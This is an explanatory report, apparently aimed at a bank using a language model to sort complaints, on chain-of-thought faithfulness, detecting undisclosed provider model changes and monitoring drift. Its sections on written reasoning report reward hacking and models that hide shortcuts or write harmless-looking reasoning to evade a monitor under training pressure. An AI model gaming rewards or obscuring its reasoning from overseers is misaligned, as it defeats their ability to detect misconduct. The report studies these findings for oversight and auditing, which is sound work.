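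Even a correct keyword match shows only that the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the reasoning reads "A professor picked C, but I will work this out myself" and then arrives at C. A keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but a judge checking whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer would not.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of measuring faithfulness on the same 10,276 cases. A set of 38 search patterns gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Passing the unmatched cases to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7%. The gap was wider for the professor's opinion, where the patterns and panel together gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one of these two methods and seventh by the other. Young had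 no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary even more:

| Study | Cases counted | Method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | All trials | Search patterns | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Hint changed the answer | Language model as judge | 39% |
| Young | Hint changed the answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young | Hint changed the answer | Search patterns, then a panel of models | 94.8% |

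Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the counting method. The other studies used different hints and perhaps different versions of the model. If a vendor advertises that its model's reasoning is 95% faithful, the bank should ask which hints the vendor used, which cases it counted and what it accepted as an acknowledgement.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its reasons. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding good results, but a model may learn to earn the reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well.

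Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

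In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Barez and colleagues, had already found the same danger. When the training reward included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave.

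If a bank trained an open model on complaints it had received and penalised every chain of thought that mentioned a customer's nationality, the model might stop mentioning nationality while still using it to categorise complaints.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation unless someone verifies it. They set four conditions: the written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on those steps, the account must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. An account can meet these conditions without describing every calculation inside the model.

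Their examples fail these conditions in different ways. In one, a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without noting the change. The final answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would not reach it. In another, Claude receives a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. It writes out a calculation that ends in 4, but tracing the model's internal computation shows that it worked backwards from the hint.

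Barez and colleagues think the transformer architecture may be the main reason a model's written reasoning can differ from its computation. A transformer computes many things in parallel and can reach the same answer by several routes, while a written account follows one route at a time. This may be why deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that much of this evidence comes from small models.

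It also estimates how often researchers overlook the problem. GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and in 21.7% of them the method or a safety claim relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation. The share was 40% for medical papers, though there were only 35 of those.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint experiment is too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a letter to a customer can give a true reason for a decision without listing every influence on it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. For the bank, it matters little if the reasoning leaves out the date of the letter, but if it leaves out that the customer's nationality changed the category,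 it has failed to do what the bank wanted it for.

A stronger reply is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. The text is then part of the computation, and a model has difficulty planning something complicated without leaving signs of it there. Baker and colleagues found that reading the reasoning revealed reward hacking. Monitoring can also work with an incomplete account, as long as the text reveals misconduct often enough to be worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models.

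Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, whatever the tokens mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. They suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

On that basis, the bank's sorting task is a poor candidate for relying on written reasoning, because a capable model can probably file a letter in one of eight categories without writing anything first. The bank can check by running the same labelled letters with and without reasoning. If accuracy is 94% both ways, the model does not need the written steps for most letters, and there is little reason to treat them as the real computation. A model that investigates a disputed payment across several databases is more likely to need its written steps, so its reasoning should be more informative.

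OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable. It studied two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improved the first. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second.

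The second measure already differs between providers. Cheng reports that Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that as of October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more than any newer model. As for architecture, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth to do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. Reasoning done this way does not appear in any text that a deployer could read.

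### What a deployer can tell a customer

When the customer with the foreign passport asks why the complaint went to the fees team, the bank can accurately report what the model wrote, but it should not present that text as the reason. Even saying "our system's notes mention the £30 charge" is risky, because most customers will take it to mean that the complaint went to the fees team because of the charge.

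The bank can treat the model's account as a hypothesis and test it. For this letter, deleting the wording in the web form's footer changed the category and deleting the sentence about the £30 did not, so the model's account was wrong. Once repeated runs have ruled out chance, the bank can tell the customer what its test found: "Wording on our own web form affected how our system sorted your letter. Without it, the system sends the letter to the discrimination team." Another person could repeat that test.

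The bank should also not tell the customer that nationality played no part merely because the reasoning never mentioned it. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the written reasoning did not mention race or gender even when changing those details reversed the decision. To support that claim, the bank would have to change the nationality in the letter and in others like it, and compare the results.

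If the model's reasoning cites the customer's nationality as a reason, the bank should investigate at once. The reasoning may misdescribe the cause, but other customers could be treated the same way while the bank waits for proof. If a member of staff then reads the letter and decides where it belongs, the bank can give the customer that person's reasons for the new decision, but those reasons do not explain why the model misfiled the letter.

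## How can a deployer tell that the provider has changed the model?

Another person can repeat the bank's footer test only while the provider keeps serving the same system. If the provider changes it, the same letter and prompt may produce a different category even though the bank has changed nothing. Providers announce only some of these changes, so a deployer has to compare the system's outputs over time to find the rest.

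### What can change behind a stable name

The model name in a deployer's requests may be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different version. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. Google and Anthropic also state in their documentation that their aliases move to newer versions.

The system can change even if the version does not. To save money, a provider may store the model's weights at a lower numerical precision (quantisation), which slightly alters its calculations. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, discloses the precision it uses, but the other six hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined do not. Hosts can also add classifiers to filter content. Microsoft's Azure does this by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same OpenAI model might reject a letter on one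 service and sort it on the other.

System prompts can change suddenly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

Identical requests can also produce different outputs because they may run on different chips, or alongside different requests from other customers, which changes how the computer rounds numbers. The rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can decide the category when "fees" and "discrimination" are almost tied.

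### Two snapshots of GPT-4

The study that made the problem widely known is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
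| The same code, with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The code results depended heavily on what the test counted. The prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshot put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. Without the marks, the June code was better than the March code. The bank could have the same problem if its model began to answer "Category: fees" instead of "fees". Software that expected a single word might then file every letter under "other", even though the model had sorted them correctly.

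The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised the first version of the study for treating changes in behaviour as a loss of ability. That version tested only prime numbers. The essay added 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". It argued that neither snapshot was really checking for divisors.

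Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Chen's team sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while the essay excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot could probably recognise easy composites but not hard ones. Whichever account is right, the essay accepts that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a loss of ability.

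A single accuracy score also doesn't show how many answers changed. On the medical questions, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. If no answer moved from one wrong option to another, 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% went from wrong to right.

OpenAI had labelled these snapshots by date, so the study did not detect a silent update. It shows what a business risks when it uses an alias and the provider points that alias to a new snapshot.

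### Anthropic's serving faults

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traced users' complaints about poor answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025 to three bugs in its servers. Pinning a snapshot, which means requesting one dated version by name, would not have prevented these bugs.

The longest-lasting bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the bug worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

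Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word. The third bug arose because parts of the system calculated at different precisions and could rank different tokens as most likely. An attempt to fix this exposed a deeper fault, which sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also said it never lowers quality because of demand. Anthropic marked the problem as resolved on 17 September in the incident report on its status page, *Model output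 quality* (2025), but wrote in its postmortem that the routing fix was still being rolled out on Amazon's Bedrock service.

A deployer would have struggled to notice the early stage. Suppose the bank had used Sonnet 4, and the model misfiled 20% of misrouted letters instead of the usual 6%. With 0.8% of its 10,000 daily letters misrouted, the bank would have had about 11 extra errors a day, but its daily count of around 600 errors typically varies by about 24 by chance. If 16% of letters had gone to the wrong servers for a whole day, the bank would have had about 224 extra errors, which a bank that counts its errors would find hard to miss.

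### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much providers reveal about changes to their models. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, change logs and notice periods. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23, and Meta lowest with 8.

Eight of the nine providers keep a public change log, but fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing models, while launches and prices are covered much better. Seven publish numerical results from safety tests, yet outsiders could not match any provider's served model to the safety evaluation that describes it. For example, developers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which snapshot produced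 them. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it tested, but outsiders still cannot confirm that this version answers their requests.

A single rater assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently. The scores measure public disclosure, so a low score does not show that a provider changes its models more often or less carefully.

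Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five providers restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could extend to benchmarking. These clauses probably aren't aimed at a bank that privately tests its own letters, but the bank should check its contract before publishing a comparison.

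Five providers document a way to pin a snapshot. Pinning protects the bank when an alias is moved to a new model, but not when the system around the model changes. It is also temporary, because providers eventually retire old snapshots. The version name returned with each answer is only the provider's statement about what it served. Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation but does not prevent the system from changing.

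Stronger guarantees are technically possible. Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, and customers can still request old deployments by that code. Anyone who recorded the code during a test can later confirm that Replicate is serving an identical copy of what they tested.

### Tracking log probabilities

A deployer that gets token probabilities can detect changes too small to affect any answer. If the probability of "fees" falls from 0.71 to 0.66, the bank still records "fees", but the log probability falls from −0.34 to −0.42. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on these log probabilities that uses the single letter "x" as its prompt.

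The software sends "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that return them usually give between 5 and 20. The software repeats the request $N$ times, and does the same again later. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the software assigns it the lowest value on that list. It then averages each token's log probabilities for the earlier and later periods and computes

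$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}^{(1)}_i - \bar{a}^{(2)}_i\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}^{(1)}_i$ and $\bar{a}^{(2)}_i$ are the two averages for token $i$. Suppose there are only two tokens. The average for one goes from −0.50 to −0.62, and the average for the other goes from −1.20 to −1.02. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.18, so $S$ is 0.15.

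Since log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, $S$ is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. A permutation test shows whether 0.15 is unusual. The software mixes the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two new groups of $N$, and computes $S$ again. If the system has not changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" mean nothing, and a random split should often give a value as large as the real one. After $B$ random splits, the p-value is

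$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \geq S\}$$

where $S^{(b)}$ is the value from split $b$. If only 4 of 1,000 splits reach 0.15, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation.

To compare this test with others, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They made some by training the model a little further, some by deleting weights, and some by adding random noise. One rival method compared accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The other, model equality testing, compares longer texts.

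| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The margins of error for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the evidence for a difference in cost is stronger than the evidence for a difference in accuracy. Tracking could often detect a single step of further training, but all the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of training that makes much smaller changes to the model.

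### Changes found in commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. They used a strict rule for detecting changes, because hourly testing at a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 438 false alarms a year per endpoint. They compared one day's responses with the next and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

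They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. This is only partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The companies that mainly host open models also had more suspected changes per endpoint, about one a year, compared with about one every four years for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. A bank that rents an open model from a host therefore cannot rely on the published weights to keep the service stable.

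Most of these changes cannot be checked against an independent record. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method fails where providers withhold probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also refuse requests for such short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test query and keep returning the same answer.

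### Tests that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works without probabilities. A deployer collects several answers to each of about 25 prompts, then collects new answers to the same prompts later. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

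where $L$ is the maximum length. It averages this count over pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and mixed pairs, always comparing answers to the same prompt. The distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers at 14, and an old and a new answer at 11, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the system has not changed, an old and a new answer match about as often as two old or two new ones, and the distance is close to zero. A permutation test can again show whether the distance is larger than chance would explain.

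With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power (detection rate) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) It did much worse on the small changes made by Chauvin and colleagues, where its AUC was 0.670.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection and states that Together AI did not see the results before publication. A closed model has no published weights, so the bank would have to save a set of answers at launch for comparison.

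Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to use text alone. Their method, B3IT, looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. With the softmax formula for token probabilities, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

When two tokens tie for the highest score, each appears half the time. Suppose an update raises the first token's score, $z_1$, by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises to about 51%, a change that would take thousands of queries to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to more than 99%. A prompt without a near-tie gives the same token before and after the update at this low temperature, so it can't be used to detect the change.

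B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first token varies, called border inputs. It samples five of them 50 times to record their normal behaviour. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. On altered open models like those in the earlier study, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

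In a live test, B3IT checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. B3IT does not work on every endpoint, as its search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. It also cannot be used when a model reasons before answering and the provider hides that reasoning, because the first token is then invisible.

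Another text-only test, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), monitors endpoints with ordinary-language prompts. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Cai and colleagues that tests based on outputs alone are unreliable when a provider makes a subtle substitution. Such tests are better suited to catching undisclosed maintenance than deliberate deception.

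### Deciding whether a change matters

A detected change isn't necessarily harmful. The provider may have fixed a bug, or replaced some chips without changing any complaint's category. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance and accuracy on coding problems, with an $R^2$ of 0.392. An alarm from "x" is a reason for the bank to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether the model now sorts complaints better or worse.

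For that, the bank needs a regression set, a fixed collection of labelled cases that it reruns when the system may have changed. Because these letters stay the same, a change in the results cannot come from customers writing about new subjects. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed systems, measure the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions:

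$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives for case $x$. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero identifies cases to inspect and is not itself a failure. The measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a worse reply to a customer whose letter stays in the same category.

Suppose the bank's set has 800 letters, 100 from each category. It tests a new snapshot and gets these results:

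| Letters | Old version correct | New version correct | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 736 | 744 | 14 | 22 |
| The 100 about discrimination | 90 | 82 | 9 | 1 |

Another four letters move from one wrong category to another, so 40 outcomes differ and $D$ is 5%. Overall accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the model gets eight fewer discrimination letters right. The 5% applies only to this set, in which discrimination letters are far more common than in the bank's daily post.

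Some of the 40 differences may be random. When Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion questions to the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Between the two snapshots, 27% differed. So the bank should run the old version twice as well. If those runs disagree on 4% of letters, a $D$ of 5% is weak evidence of a general change. The discrimination letters would still be a concern, because if random changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time.

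### Holding back an update

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that deployers write down the minimum performance they need in each area of risk, test each area separately, and block an update that falls short until someone has reviewed it. They call the final check a compatibility gate. The bank's gate might require at least 88 correct discrimination letters and no loss in overall accuracy. The new snapshot gets only 82 right, so the bank keeps the old one.

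The idea has been tested only on a small scale. Chishti and colleagues manually ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models through the public chat website. Code for databases and logins remained stable between models, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. They suggest the provider may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also explain the failure.

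They acknowledge that choosing thresholds is difficult. One of their examples requires 100% of outputs to have the correct format. If a model gets the format right 99.9% of the time, more than half of all runs of 800 letters will contain at least one mistake. A gate that strict would block many harmless updates, and staff might start to override it.

A gate can hold back an update only if the deployer can refuse it. If the bank has pinned a snapshot, it can test the next one while the pinned one handles the letters, but it must finish before the provider retires the pinned one. If the provider updates the model without telling the bank, the new version is already sorting complaints by the time the bank tests it. The gate can then only alert the bank to a problem, so the bank needs a plan for responding.

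The bank can use a cheap hourly check to decide when to rerun its regression set, but it should also rerun the set on a regular schedule because the check can miss some changes. For example, if the provider adds a classifier that blocks letters quoting racial slurs, the answer to the check's prompt, "x", will stay the same.

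## How is drift detected in a deployer's own traffic?

The bank has to monitor the letters that arrive each day and what the system does with them, because rerunning the regression set cannot show that customers have started to write about something new or that the bank has changed its own rules.

### Input drift and concept drift

The letters $x$ and their right categories $y$ at time $t$ follow a joint distribution that splits into two parts:

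$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$$

Input drift, or data drift, changes the first part, and concept drift changes the second.

Suppose the bank launches an instalment card, and customers begin to write things like "my third split never went through". These letters soon make up 8% of the total. If the model sorts 80% of them correctly and still sorts 94% of the others correctly, overall accuracy falls from 94% to 0.92 × 94% + 0.08 × 80% = 92.9%. If it sorted 96% of the new letters correctly, overall accuracy would rise slightly.

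Now suppose the bank decides that complaints from customers who were tricked into making a transfer belong under "fraud" instead of "payments". These complaints are 3% of all letters. Customers still write the same kinds of letters and the model still gives the same answers, but most of its answers to these complaints are now wrong. Overall accuracy drops from 94% to about 91% until someone updates the prompt.

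*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also describes label shift, in which the shares of the categories change but the kinds of letters within each category stay the same. For example, a wave of scams would increase the share of fraud letters. Label shift can also change the right answer for ambiguous letters, because "a payment I don't recognise" is more likely to mean fraud during the wave.

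### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom a scorecard was built. It compares the share of cases in each group at launch, $q_j$, with the share now, $p_j$:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_{j} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

If one complaint category grows from 10% to 15% of the traffic and the rest falls from 90% to 85%, the index is

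$$0.05 \times \ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} - 0.05 \times \ln\frac{0.85}{0.90} = 0.0203 + 0.0029 \approx 0.023$$

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. By either rule, 0.023 is nothing to worry about. But at 10,000 letters a day, the category has grown from 1,000 letters to 1,500, and chance typically moves that count by only about 30.

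The usual thresholds don't depend on the number of cases. Even when nothing has changed, random variation gives the index an average of roughly $(k-1)/n$ for $k$ groups and $n$ cases. For two groups and 10,000 letters, the average is 0.0001, and the index exceeds 0.0004 by chance on only about one day in twenty. The bank's 0.023 is about sixty times that 0.0004. For ten groups and 50 cases, the average is 0.18, so random variation alone can set off an alarm at 0.2.

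In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. With ten groups and an alarm threshold of 0.2, the index raised false alarms on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 cases, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200.

Significance tests have the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few people would consider the change important. They propose an effect size that does not depend on the number of cases:

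$$\Gamma = \sum_j q_j\,\frac{|p_j - q_j|}{\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}}$$

They suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The change among the 100,000 customers scores 0.01, but the bank's growing category scores 0.17. The bank's change is therefore below the threshold in one rule of thumb and above it in the other. Both thresholds are conventions, and neither measures harm. The bank would do better to record the index over several ordinary months to see how much it normally varies, then decide how large a change would justify reading a sample of letters.

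The index is also insensitive to changes in small categories. If discrimination complaints doubled from 1% to 2% of letters, the index would reach only 0.007, and their share would have to exceed 6% for the index to pass 0.1. The bank can also track the relative change in each category, which would be 100% in this example. The index becomes infinite if a category receives no letters one day, so the software needs a rule for that case.

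### Comparing the wording of letters

The letters can change even when each category's share stays the same, for instance if complaints about the instalment card spread across the categories in the usual proportions. To compare the letters themselves, the bank can use a model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A two-sample test then checks whether the old and new embeddings could plausibly come from the same distribution.

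The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao and colleagues used to compare a model's answers, also works here. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$k(u, v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for very different ones, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls. The averages combine in the same way as for answers. If the average similarity is 0.62 between two old letters, 0.66 between two new letters, and 0.58 between an old and a new letter, the result is 0.62 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.12. A permutation test again shows whether chance could explain this result.

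*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies the same measure to a language-model API's traffic to find customers who are trying to copy the model. Each of their queries looks plausible, so the detector compares a whole window of queries with ordinary traffic. Detecting drift requires the same approach, because no single letter about a missed instalment is unusual.

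The test can easily miss a narrow change. Singh raised people's ages in the census data by up to 20 years and changed nothing else. With default settings, MMD almost never detected this, while a simpler test of one feature at a time detected up to 90% of the days with drift. MMD could likewise miss a change in 1% of the bank's letters because it averages over all of them. The result also doesn't identify what changed, so someone has to read the new letters that least resemble the old ones. The bank must also keep the same version of the embedding model, or an update will look like drift in the letters.

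### Output signals

The system's outputs are easier to monitor. The bank can record the length of drafted replies, the rate of refusals, the share of letters in each category, and the number of letters the software puts under "other" because it received no valid answer. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, recommends tracking output length and similarity to earlier outputs because ordinary error monitoring counts failed requests, and a request can succeed but return a wrong answer.

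Variety is worth tracking too. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a recommendation system that became highly repetitive while its accuracy measures stayed healthy. Its operators confirmed the problem one to two weeks later, when they measured the entropy of its output:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

If the bank's system used eight standard replies equally often, $H$ would be 2.08. If one reply went to 93% of customers and the others to 1% each, $H$ would be 0.39. A reviewer reading the replies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

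An output signal does not show the cause of a change. Refusals may rise because more customers quote slurs or because the provider has added a filter. The bank can rerun its regression set to find out which is more likely. If the results on those fixed letters are the same as before, the incoming letters have probably changed.

Some companies also have a second language model, an LLM judge, score every output. A falling score may mean that the judge has changed rather than the product. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes in the product cannot affect those scores, so any shift in them indicates a change in the judge.

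### Control charts for gradual change

A small change can stay below a daily alarm level for weeks. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses from day to day:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + n_t - \mu - \kappa\right)$$

Here $n_t$ is the day's count, $\mu$ is the normal count, and $\kappa$ is an allowance for random variation. Suppose the bank normally files 400 letters a day under "other", with a standard deviation of 20. It sets $\kappa$ to 10 and the alarm level to 100. Counts of 415, 428, 404 and 431 then give sums of 5, 23, 17 and 38.

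If the average rises to 420, the sum grows by about 10 a day and reaches the alarm level after about 10 days. An alarm that goes off only when a single day's count exceeds 460 would take about 44 days on average. If the average doesn't change, each alarm would go off by mistake about once every two to three years.

These figures assume that the days are independent. Complaints rise after weekends and billing dates, so the bank should compare each count with what is normal for that kind of day. It should also keep the launch period as its baseline, because comparing each week only with the previous one can hide a slow change indefinitely.

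*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025), a paper from American Express, adapts control charts to systems whose true labels arrive late. The evidence comes from simulations.

### False alarms from repeated tests

If the bank runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. If it tests 20 signals a day, it can expect about one false alarm a day, and staff will soon stop looking at the alarms.

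The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 signals tested daily over 30 days, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.00008, which makes real changes harder to detect. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms but somewhat reduces sensitivity. However, the paper's tables show identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction for batches of 50 to 200 cases, so they do not support the claim that it greatly reduces false alarms.

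Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that a simple correction for repeated testing is too conservative because it ignores the dependence between tests. They use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the results are checked. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a bet.

Suppose people label a random sample of the bank's letters, and the bank wants an alarm if the error rate exceeds 6%. The software starts with a stake of 1. It doubles the stake after each error and multiplies it by 0.936 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 6%, the average multiplier is

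$$0.06 \times 2 + 0.94 \times 0.936 \approx 1$$

The stake therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the error rate is really 12%, the stake reaches 20 after about 130 labelled letters on average.

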